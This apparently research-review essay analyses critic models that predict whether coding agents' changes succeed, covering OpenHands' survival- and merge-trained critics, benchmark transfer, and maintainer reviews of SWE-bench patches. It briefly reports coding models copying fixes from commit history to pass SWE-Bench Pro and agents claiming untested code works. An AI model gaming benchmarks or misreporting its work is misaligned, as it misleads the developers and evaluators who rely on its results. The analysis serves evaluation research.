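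The training set has 150,290 segments from real use and 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym, the benchmark that Pan and colleagues built. Training took 9,658 steps, which matches one pass through all 154,528 examples in batches of 16. Only 4,266 of the segments from real use have a survival label, while every benchmark run has a test verdict. Almost half of the survival-trained critic's success labels therefore come from the benchmark. The share is about a third for the merge-trained critic, which has 8,203 labels from real use.

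In outline, the critic tries to reduce this quantity for each segment:

loss = error on the features + m × error on success

Here m is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 otherwise. The 146,024 real training segments with no survival label contribute to training only through the features. Each supplies 15 yes-or-no labels for faults by the agent or the infrastructure, about 2.2 million in total, plus labels for the user's reply if there was one.

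A segment without a known outcome can still train the critic to detect patterns, such as an agent claiming that a CSV export works without ever running it. The success output shares the model's internal layers with the feature outputs, so it can use what those layers learn from such segments. Since the critic can learn to find these patterns in a long log without outcome labels, the few thousand it has are mainly needed to train it on how the patterns relate to success.

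This works only if the features are related to success and o3 labels them reasonably well. To test whether the features help, Wang and colleagues also trained critics to predict only success.

### Turning survival into a training target

A survival score can be any fraction from 0 to 1, while a merge label is always 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training on these fractions:

- "BCE-floor" counts a segment as a success only if its survival is exactly 1.
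- "BCE-round" counts it as a success if its survival is at least 0.5.
- "MSE" has the critic predict the fraction itself.

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) gives an error of −ln p when the target is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, where p is the critic's predicted chance of success. The error grows quickly as the critic becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between predicted and actual survival across segments.

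Suppose the critic gives the first CSV segment, with its survival of 0.8, a score of 0.7.

| Method | Target for the first segment | Target for the second segment | Error on the first segment | Training pushes the first segment's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCE-floor | 0 | 1 | 1.20 | Down, towards 0 |
| BCE-round | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | Up, towards 1 |
| MSE | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.01 | Slightly up, towards 0.8 |

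BCE-floor is the only method that treats the first segment as a failure. That seems fair here, because the agent got the sort order wrong, but it would do the same if a reviewer had only renamed a variable. It is also likely to favour small changes. If every line had an independent 1% chance of being rewritten, a 5-line change would survive intact 95% of the time and a 200-line change only 13% of the time. Real edits come in clusters, so the difference is probably smaller, but a long, good change still has more lines that could be rewritten.

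BCE-round ignores small edits, including those that fix real mistakes. MSE keeps the most information, but it trains the critic to match the exact fraction even when that fraction depends on how many lines a new email column happened to touch.

BCE-floor and BCE-round give different targets only when survival is at least 0.5 but below 1. More than two thirds of the labelled segments survived completely, so the two methods agree on most of the data.

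## Testing benchmark-trained critics on real work

Wang and colleagues trained one version of their critic only on the 4,238 benchmark runs from SWE-Gym and tested it on the real segments they had set aside, where it did no better than guessing. They concluded that benchmark-trained critics do not transfer to real work, and OpenHands cites this as its reason for training on users' sessions. However, the experiment changed several things at once, and the same critic also chose badly on a benchmark, so poor transfer may not fully explain the failure.

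### What real data added

Wang and colleagues trained the other six versions on the same benchmark runs plus real segments. They tested each of these six on the outcome it was trained to predict, and tested the benchmark-only version on both outcomes.

| Training data | AUC on merges | AUC on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real segments added, success labels only | 0.64 | 0.65 |
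| Real segments and behavioural features added | 0.58 | 0.69 (BCE-floor), 0.54 (BCE-round), 0.51 (MSE) |

Wang and colleagues write that the critics trained with real data score 0.64 to 0.69, but only three of the six fall in that range. The MSE critic used the same real segments and features as the best version and still performed close to chance, so real data is clearly not sufficient, though it may be necessary.

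The behavioural features did not reliably help either. They lowered the AUC on merges from 0.64 to 0.58. On survival, they helped only the BCE-floor critic, while the other two did worse than the critic without features.

In its summary for users, OpenHands lists the scores of 0.58 and 0.69 but leaves out the 0.64 and 0.65. It concludes that code survival is a stronger training signal than merging. But the 0.58 and 0.69 are scores for predicting different outcomes, on partly different segments, and survival may be easier to predict. Without features, the two critics scored almost the same. A fair comparison would test both critics against both outcomes.

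F1 would have hidden the failure, since the benchmark-trained critic reached 0.85 on merges by accepting practically every segment.

### How much could be chance

The earlier formula for a guessing critic gives the standard error of these AUCs. It uses the share of successes, which equals the precision of a critic that accepts everything.

| | Merges | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Test segments | 1,547 | 1,083 |
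| Share of successes | 75% | 54% |
| Standard error if segments are independent | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Standard error if each conversation counts once | 0.034 | 0.030 |

Both the 0.45 on survival and the 0.48 are compatible with guessing if segments from the same conversation are strongly correlated. The segments come from only 386 conversations, and in the worst case each conversation counts as one observation. The 0.45 is then 1.7 standard errors below 0.5, and the 0.48 is less than one standard error below. If the segments were independent, the 0.45 would be nearly three standard errors below 0.5, which would suggest that the critic's scores were inversely related to survival.

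The improvement from real data is too large to be chance. Real data raised the AUC by up to 0.16 on merges and 0.24 on survival, while the difference between two critics has a standard error of only about 0.04 to 0.05, even with the larger standard errors. The effect of the features is less certain, since the loss of 0.06 on merges and the gain of 0.04 on survival are each only about one standard error. The 0.69 is the best of four results on the same test set, so it is probably slightly too high.

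The test segments also differ from the training segments. At most 54% of the test segments with a survival label survived completely, compared with at least 72% of those used for training. AUC does not depend directly on the success rate, but a gap this large suggests that the two sets contain different kinds of work.

### Faults that stop predicting failure

The behavioural features offer one explanation for the poor transfer. For each feature, Wang and colleagues compared the success rates of segments with and without it. A value of −0.21 means segments with the feature succeeded 21 percentage points less often.

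| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood intention | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Incomplete implementation | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.01 |
| Insufficient testing | −0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Loop behaviour | −0.20 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| Insufficient debugging | −0.18 | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| Insufficient analysis | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| File management errors | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
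| Scope creep | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| User asks to undo or remove work | no replies | no replies | −0.13 |

In Wang and colleagues' table, eight of the 13 agent faults are positively associated with success in real use. Only six of the 13 associations differ significantly from zero, and four of those are positive: loops, file management errors, scope creep and risky actions. The table therefore does not support their claim that in real use "the same behavioral issues generally remain negatively associated with success". They also describe the effects as weaker and noisier than on benchmarks, and the effects are certainly weaker.

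Loops are unlikely to make code better. A more likely explanation is that when an agent gets stuck and the user gives up, the segment often has no outcome label, so the loops left in the data are mostly ones the agent got out of. Longer, more ambitious jobs may also contain more loops and matter more to the user. A risky action such as pushing to the main branch could itself help the code survive.

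A short calculation shows how much a critic loses when a fault stops predicting failure. Suppose a critic scores segments using only one fault, giving a low score to those that have it. If p is the share of segments with the fault, q the overall success rate and Δ the difference in success rates from the table, then

AUC = 0.5 − Δ · p(1 − p) / (2q(1 − q))

If a quarter of segments contain the fault and half of all segments succeed, the AUC is 0.5 − 0.375Δ. Insufficient testing has a Δ of −0.21 on SWE-bench, which would give an AUC of 0.58. In real use its Δ is −0.01, so the same critic would score 0.504. A critic that learned from benchmarks to look for skipped tests and unfinished code would therefore do little better than guessing in real use, even if it detected these faults perfectly.

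The strongest sign of failure in real use is a request to undo or remove work. A critic trained only on benchmark runs has no examples of such requests in its training data.

### The same critic on SWE-bench

The benchmark-trained critic did worse than random selection even on SWE-bench, so the change from benchmarks to real work can't be the whole problem. Wang and colleagues tested it on eight attempts per task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the critic's picks succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random picks. The difference of 12.3 points is about three standard errors.

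Its AUC of 0.59 on SWE-bench seems to contradict this, but that figure is pooled across tasks, so higher scores on easy tasks may have raised it. The figure also apparently covers more than the mixed-outcome tasks, since 69% of the attempts used to calculate it succeeded.

Results for the two backbones, the language models that drove the agent, help locate the problem. The table shows how many percentage points each survival-trained critic gained or lost against random picks, with the benchmark-trained critic for comparison.

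| Critic | Best of 4 Sonnet attempts | Best of 4 Opus attempts | Best of all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Real data, success only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Real data and features, BCE-floor | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Real data and features, BCE-round | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Real data and features, MSE | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the success-only critic overfits to Sonnet, while critics with features work on both backbones. Each figure has a standard error of at least 4 points, so the losses of 8 to 9 points on Opus are reasonably good evidence of a problem. The BCE-floor critic's gains are too small to be good evidence that it chooses well within either backbone, and the BCE-round critic did slightly worse than random on Opus.

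How well the critics choose within each backbone does not fully explain the last column. When a critic picks from all eight attempts, it must choose either its top Sonnet attempt or its top Opus attempt. If the benchmark-trained critic had chosen between these two at random, its result would have been around −2.5, the average of +3.9 and −8.8. It lost 12.3 points, so it must often have picked the worse of the two. The MSE critic shows this more clearly, because it was slightly above random within both backbones and still lost 12.3 points overall.

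A general preference for Sonnet's attempts could produce such a loss, because Opus was the stronger model. OpenHands' leaderboard ranked Opus 4.5 first among nine models at resolving issues. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists OpenHands success rates of 79.0% with Opus and 74.6% with Sonnet.

The two models did equally well on tasks where all eight attempts had the same result, so the difference between them comes entirely from the 148 mixed-outcome tasks. A gap of 4.4 points on all 500 tasks is therefore about 15 points on those 148. On these tasks, always picking Sonnet would score about 7 points below random selection, and always picking Opus would score about 7 points above it.

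By this estimate, a preference for one backbone could explain more than half of the benchmark-trained critic's loss. It could also explain nearly half of the best critic's 15.9-point gain, and that part would come from recognising the stronger model's work rather than from judging individual attempts. The gap between the models may have been larger in these runs. Knowing how often each critic picked each model would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues do not report this.

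The benchmark-trained critic failed to carry over to real work and also to another set of benchmark runs, where tests decided what counted as success. Those runs had different tasks and, in all likelihood, different backbones from the ones it was trained on. Whatever the exact cause, the gap between benchmarks and real work does not fully explain the failure.

### Better critics from benchmark data

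A lack of training data is one possible reason. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained critics on different amounts of benchmark data and had them choose among up to 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. As the number of attempts grew, critics trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better, while those trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes chose worse.

Shum and colleagues explain that each additional attempt is another chance for the critic to give something unfamiliar a very high score. One such mistake is enough to make it pick a bad attempt. Wang and colleagues' critic, with 4,238 examples, shows a similar pattern. Its success rate fell from 49.2% with two attempts to choose from to 45.6% with eight.

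Training on SWE-Gym can produce a much better critic than Wang and colleagues'. Shum and colleagues trained a critic only on SWE-Gym runs, and it had an AUC of 0.776 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.742 on attempts by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised the success rate from 51.6% to 58.8% for Flash and from 67.0% to 71.4% for Max. The amount of data is not the only possible explanation for the difference between the two critics, because the agents were different and Shum and colleagues' base model has 30 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion for Wang and colleagues' critic.

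Training a critic on runs from a different backbone did little harm in their experiments. A critic trained on Claude Sonnet 4's runs had AUCs of 0.778 and 0.728 on the two Qwen models' attempts, compared with 0.785 and 0.727 when training used the Qwen models' own runs. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found that leaving out the agent's own attempts did more harm, but they used far fewer runs.

Shum and colleagues also tested Pan and colleagues' older critic on these newer agents. Its AUC was respectable, at 0.776 for Flash and 0.752 for Max, but the attempts it picked solved slightly fewer tasks than a single attempt would have. Wang and colleagues similarly found an acceptable AUC across tasks but poor choices within them. The critic's limit of about 32,000 tokens may be part of the problem, since only one in eight trajectories in Shum and colleagues' context-length tests fit within it.

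*SWE-World* (2026) reports better results for older critics. Choosing among eight attempts, two of them raised an agent's success rate from 55.0% to just under 60%, although one critic's results fluctuated as the number of attempts grew. With a newer critic, which predicts a detailed test report before giving its verdict, the success rate reached 68.2%.

These studies suggest that the failure on SWE-bench is a weakness of one small critic. They provide little evidence about the critic's failure on real segments, because they all measure success with benchmark tests.

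### Differences between benchmarks

A critic's accuracy can also vary widely among benchmark tasks. In October 2026, Hu and Chong tested their SWE-Critix model on 43,445 held-out runs from three sources of tasks, and its accuracy ranged from 62% to 82%. A critic that always answered "pass" would have been right about two thirds of the time, because that share of the runs had passed their tests.

| Source of tasks | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "pass" | AUC of the verdicts |
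|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 62% | 68% | 0.60 |
| SWE-rebench | 78% | 65% | 0.78 |
| SWE-smith | 82% | 66% | 0.76 |

The last column is calculated from Hu and Chong's counts. For a critic that answers only yes or no, AUC is the average of the share of passing runs it accepts and the share of failing runs it rejects. By this measure, SWE-smith is no longer the easiest source, because the critic accepted 92% of its passing runs but rejected only 61% of the failing ones.

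All the runs used one agent, OpenHands, and one backbone, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The critic had also trained on other tasks from all three sources, but its AUC on R2E-Gym was still close to the 0.59 that Wang and colleagues' small critic had on SWE-bench.

Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym had too little training data. This is possible, but it still had a fair amount. The test set contains a random fifth of the issues, so the other four fifths should have included about 23,000 R2E-Gym runs before the researchers balanced passes and failures. That is more than five times the benchmark data in Wang and colleagues' experiment. R2E-Gym's tasks may instead be harder to judge. Since a critic can do this badly on one benchmark source and well on another, a low score on real work need not be due to something unique to real work.

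Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, report better transfer with a critic that gives advice instead of scores. They had Claude Opus 4.6 comment every few steps on agents' errors in runs on 500 benchmark tasks, and trained small models to write similar comments. Their 4-billion-parameter critic, the same size as Wang and colleagues', improved six agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. It had trained on runs by agents built on only two language models, so most of the six were new to it.

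Their critics also helped with seven programming languages that were absent from training, but the gains were only 2.6 to 3.6 points. A critic's advice may carry over more easily than its scores, because the agent can ignore a bad suggestion and the critic does not have to predict whether the task will succeed. Like Wang and colleagues' features, the comments come from a stronger model that describes what the agent did wrong. These descriptions may be more useful to a small critic than a few thousand pass-or-fail results.

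A critic can also work without being trained on benchmark runs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* used the same prompted model to choose among attempts on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found gains with two agent programs besides the one in its main experiments. But here too, success still meant passing tests. No independent group appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment with real outcomes.

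### What else changed with the data

Differences in the amount of training data confound the comparison, more for some critics than for others. The critics with behavioural features trained on about 154,500 examples, 36 times as many as the benchmark-only critic. The success-only critics needed outcome labels, so they had at most 8,504 examples for survival and 12,441 for merges, including benchmark runs. That is at most two to three times as many as the benchmark-only critic had, yet these critics still reached 0.65 and 0.64. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the kind of data matters, although the amount of data also differed.

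The work was also different. A SWE-Gym run begins with a complete bug report and contains one request. In the thousands of real sessions in *SWE-chat*, users asked for version-control operations such as commits in 12.6% of prompts, and they corrected, rejected or reported failures in the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. A critic trained on SWE-Gym was not trained on requests like "now put it back the way it was", which make sense only with the earlier conversation. It might fail on such requests even if developers judged success by the same standard as the tests.

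The critics trained with real data also had an advantage because their training and test segments came from users of the same product. Wang and colleagues separated the two sets by conversation, but they don't mention separating them by project or user. A critic could therefore score well on merges partly by recognising projects that accept nearly everything.

Merges can be very predictable within one dataset. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) predicted them from features of pull requests using simple regression models, with an AUC of 0.960 for agents' pull requests and 0.878 for people's. The models were trained on other pull requests from the same dataset, so these figures don't show how well they would do elsewhere. The same caution applies to the 0.69. Wang and colleagues warn that a critic may not transfer to other users or products.

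Noisy outcome labels make every critic look worse. If successes and failures are equally common and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, then

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) · (true AUC − 0.5)

With a quarter of the labels wrong, a critic's measured AUC is only half as far from 0.5 as its true AUC. A true AUC of 0.78 would be measured as 0.64, and one of 0.59 as about 0.545. So even if the benchmark-trained critic had judged real work as well as it judged SWE-bench attempts, its measured AUC might have been only 0.545. Its actual AUCs were below that by about two standard errors for merges and three for survival, using the larger standard errors. The critic probably did judge real work less well than SWE-bench attempts, but it was only slightly better than chance on those.

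Errors that follow a pattern might explain why other critics did better on the same labels, but random noise cannot. For example, if survival labels favour small changes, a critic trained on them can raise its AUC by favouring small changes too, without judging the code any better. A benchmark-trained critic has no chance to learn that bias.

### A cleaner test

The most useful next experiment would be to test a critic that works well on benchmarks on Wang and colleagues' held-out segments. One candidate is SWE-Critix, which Hu and Chong have released. It was trained on OpenHands runs of up to 64,000 tokens, so it should be able to process most of the segments. If it also scored near 0.5, the case against benchmark training would be much stronger. A score of 0.60 or more would suggest that the original critic was too weak.

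To find out what causes a failure, researchers would need to train critics on benchmark and real data while holding everything else fixed:

- The critics should have the same base model, the same training method and the same number of success labels, for example 4,000 each.
- The same agent and backbone should have produced both sets of runs.
- The real data should include only the first segment of each conversation, so that every example has one request and no earlier history.
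- No project or user should appear in both training and test data.

Both critics should then be tested on both SWE-bench and real segments. Every critic in the original experiment had training data that included benchmark runs, so there is no result for a critic trained only on real work. If that critic did as badly on SWE-bench as the benchmark-trained one did on real segments, the explanation would be that critics need examples of the work they will judge, without assuming that benchmark labels are especially misleading.

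This design still changes the tasks and the definition of success at the same time. To separate the two, researchers could write tests for a sample of real requests, then check the benchmark-trained critic's predictions against both the test results and whether developers merged the code. If the critic predicted the test results but not the merges, the different definition of success would explain the failure. If it couldn't predict the test results either, the unfamiliar tasks would be the more likely cause.

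Outside researchers now have data for much of this. SWE-chat includes code survival data and sessions from eight widely used agents, though about 69% of its data comes from Claude Code and all its users chose to share their logs. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent from 40,565 public repositories, with step-by-step logs and linked pull requests. Users did not have to opt in, and the dataset includes failed sessions, so it should be less affected by the selection that may have hidden failed loops in the OpenHands data. If successes and failures were evenly split, about 830 independent conversations would reduce the standard error of an AUC to 0.02.

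## Why passing the tests does not mean a change is accepted

Tests and maintainers can disagree about a patch, and the more often they do, the less a critic can learn about acceptance from test verdicts. The most direct evidence comes from reviews in which maintainers rejected some patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests. Engineers who examined the tests found that many of them also fail good patches.

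### Maintainers review patches that passed

In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

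The researchers uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, without saying whether a person or an agent had written it. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. The projects' automated checks could not run on such old code, so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. The agents also benefited because the researchers removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

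Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers also had maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. To correct for this, the researchers divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

| Average over the five models | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
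| Attempts the maintainers would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Difference in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

The first two rows are calculated from the two differences the study reports. By this calculation, the maintainers would merge about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the correction. The researchers' summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

The correction is approximate. With only 47 human patches, the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which the study's error bars don't include. Moving the 68% by one standard error in either direction changes the 58% to 53% or 64%. The correction also treats every rejection of a human patch as noise, although some of those patches may fall short of the projects' current standards.

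The corrected difference was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so it is hard to tell whether a larger difference reflects a stricter project or just a stricter reviewer.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or had bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected more of its patches for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A critic that had learned only to predict test results would probably have rated GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 about the same.

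The researchers do not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise it after feedback, which a human contributor would normally have, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The models are also more than a year old. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test pass rates, but the standard error was 5.5. For models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore gives strong evidence that merge rates are lower than test pass rates, but little evidence about whether the gap is growing.

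An earlier study, from August 2025, found similar results with an older model and far fewer patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis, and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers, who were not maintainers of either project, reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes.

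Four of the 15 changes passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable. The original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task, so the agent's work was still potentially useful. Both projects have unusually high standards, and a small team might accept the same code for an internal tool.

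### The limits of a perfect test predictor

Suppose a critic predicted every test verdict correctly, scoring passing attempts 1 and failing attempts 0. On the March 2026 averages, maintainers would merge 227 of every 1,000 attempts, all of which pass the tests. Of the 773 they would not merge, 349 pass and 424 fail. Counting ties as half, the critic's AUC against the maintainers' decisions would be

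(424 + 0.5 · 349) / 773 = 0.77

This relies on the study's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. The critic's whole advantage comes from those failing attempts. Among the attempts that pass, its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Such a critic is less useful with stronger agents, because fewer of their attempts fail the tests. If 97% of attempts passed and maintainers merged 70% of those, its AUC for predicting merges would be only 0.55. A real critic gives graded scores, so it might do somewhat better if the features it uses to predict test results also matter to maintainers. But training on test verdicts does not directly teach it to predict what maintainers will accept.

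### Tests that fail good patches

In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require an implementation detail that the issue does not mention | 49 | For a task in the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A solution that gives the function another name fails. |
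| The tests check behaviour that the issue does not mention | 26 | A SymPy developer fixed three bugs in one pull request. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three. |
| Other faults | 7 | |

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose hard tasks to audit and unfair tests make a task harder to pass. The 82 tasks are 16% of all 500, and the full share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

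The March 2026 study found less of this problem. The maintainers who took part reviewed 31 failing patches from 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible, since with so few tasks the true share of tasks with this problem could be nearly one in five. The maintainers also required more than working code, so they may have rejected some patches that OpenAI's engineers would have called correct.

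Models can pass unfair tests by guessing the missing detail or remembering it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, in Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. The best published score on the benchmark is now 97%, which leaves at most 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved. The model with that score must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks.

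In a critic's training data, a faulty task of this kind labels a patch that matches the project's own fix as a success and an equally good alternative as a failure. The critic may then learn to recognise the project's fix, which is no use for judging new work. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The replacement had similar faults

SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to avoid these problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people rewrote each task as a problem statement with a list of requirements, added interface details where necessary, and checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results. The human fixes average 107 lines across four files, compared with a median of 7 lines in SWE-bench Verified.

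In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. Agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of them (27.4% of all public tasks), while reviews by five engineers per task found faults in 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify a single space but whose hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

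The engineers also found tests that were too lenient, and chose poor test coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to expose an overly strict test than a lenient one.

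OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. It published the findings of both audits but did not list which tasks were faulty (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*), so researchers who train or check critics can't simply remove them. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset. Published accuracy figures for critics would benefit from the same practice.

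Cheating was also a problem. In June, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history. A copied patch passes the tests and may well be good code, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a new problem.

Scale AI decided to revise the benchmark instead of retiring it. Scale Labs announced SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 22 September 2026 as "cleaner" and "harder-to-game", but acknowledged that benchmarks built on GitHub issues have real limitations. These descriptions correspond to the complaints about faulty tasks and copied solutions. A better benchmark will help with future critics, but the published results for rubrics and trained critics are based mostly on SWE-bench Verified and its original tests.

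These findings suggest two reasons a change that passes the tests may not be accepted. The tests can be wrong about whether the code works, and maintainers want more than working code. Real requests also often differ from benchmark issues. Rubrics, behavioural features and real-world outcomes each help with some of these three problems more than others.

### When tests are wrong about correctness

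Lenient tests seem to be at least as common as strict ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports strengthening the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which lowered the success rates of top agents by 14.6 points on average. All top 30 agents changed rank. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the same method strengthened the tests for 97 and lowered success rates by 16.5 points. Some of the new tests could be unfair, but the results fit the March 2026 study, where maintainers found broken functionality in patches that had passed.

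A rubric grounded in the repository can correct for tests that reject good patches or accept bad ones. If its criteria are not too prescriptive, it will not require the name `get_annotation`, and it can include an edge case that the tests miss. In the Django task with the very large year, nine patches that failed a faulty test had perfect rubric scores.

However, Gerek and colleagues tuned and checked their rubrics against test verdicts, so a rubric's AUC fell when it correctly disagreed with the tests on a faulty task. Without OpenAI's labels for the individual tasks, it's hard to tell how many of the disagreements are rubric errors, and so whether rubrics are more accurate than they appear.

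Behavioural features are less suited to this problem, since an agent can test its work thoroughly and still misunderstand the issue. They could help detect copied solutions, because the trajectory shows the agent reading the project's later history. None of the 24 features in Critic Rubrics covers this behaviour, but a team could add one.

Labels based on real-world outcomes don't depend on hidden tests. But reviewers also miss bugs, and these labels don't account for fixes made after the merge. Where the code can run, better tests are probably the most reliable way to check correctness alone.

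### When working code is not enough

Maintainers also want changes that are short, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated code alone. The rubric's file change and integrity axes cover some of this. An agent that has explored the repository could write criteria about local conventions, such as using an existing helper function instead of writing a new one.

The rule against over-prescriptive criteria keeps added tests at the lowest weight, yet every test-passing patch in the August 2025 study lacked adequate tests. A rubric meant to predict acceptance should probably give added tests and similar requirements more weight than one meant to measure correctness. The project's maintainers would have to decide how much more.

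The evidence for the rubrics of both Raghavendra and colleagues and Gerek and colleagues comes mainly from agreement with tests, which can't show whether rubrics capture what maintainers want. A direct check would compare rubric scores with maintainers' decisions. The maintainers in the March 2026 study reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests, and Gerek and colleagues already have a rubric for every task. Based on the earlier figures, a judge could score the patches against those rubrics for well under a cent each. If maintainers accepted 39% of the patches, a critic that guessed would have an expected AUC of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.036, so a result of 0.60 or more would be reasonable evidence that rubrics measure something that tests don't. The real uncertainty would be a little larger, because several patches address the same task.

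Among the behavioural features, scope creep and file management errors are the closest to the maintainers' complaints about quality. No feature covers verbose code or a project's style. Scope creep and file management errors are weakly associated with test verdicts, as expected if tests ignore them. But neither was associated with failure in real use, so there is no evidence yet that they predict acceptance.

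Merge decisions measure acceptance directly, and a critic trained on them can in principle learn a project's preferences without anyone writing them down. But a single decision can be noisy. When the maintainers reviewed human patches that had already been merged, possibly by different people, they accepted only 68%. Some of this disagreement comes from the artificial setting, but a critic trained on one decision per pull request will have similar noise in its labels. Several reviewers per patch would give cleaner labels but take much more reviewer time.

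### When the request is unlike a benchmark issue

A SWE-bench task gives the agent one written issue in a well-known Python project. Snowflake, a data company, built its own benchmark from 65 of its merged pull requests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that SWE-bench projects have about 3,000 source files each, while Snowflake's main repository has 63,000, mostly in Java and C++. Agents passed 80% of trials on changes in Java alone but only 55% on changes that involved both Java and C++. The best agent still solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries, so current agents can solve tasks in a large private codebase.

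Unfamiliar code made more difference to older models. On SWE-Bench Pro, Scale Labs found that GPT-5's success rate fell from 23.1% on public projects to 14.9% on private code from startups, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. The private tasks may also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

These benchmarks still give agents single requests and check the results with tests, whereas users of Replit, a platform for building software without writing code, make one feature request after another. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reproduces this with 17 web products that agents build through 241 requests. A second agent then tests the finished products in a browser, following 544 test plans, and a build succeeds only if it passes every plan for its product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds succeeded.

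Each product has 32 plans on average. If each plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, all 32 would pass only 52% of the time, so a critic that checks each request separately could approve almost everything and still leave the user with a broken product. The models are improving fast, though, and over three releases of one model family, the success rate on the public products rose from 3% to 53%.

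Rubrics can in principle cover almost any request, including requests that produce no patch. In SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues use them to grade answers to 124 questions about how a codebase works. The questions are deliberately underspecified, as users' questions often are, and an agent has to run the software to answer them. But experts wrote those rubrics, while the evidence for automatically written rubrics comes from single issues in Python projects, and the four axes of the automatic rubrics require a diff to grade. In a long conversation, the rubric writer would also need to know which earlier decisions the user still wants.

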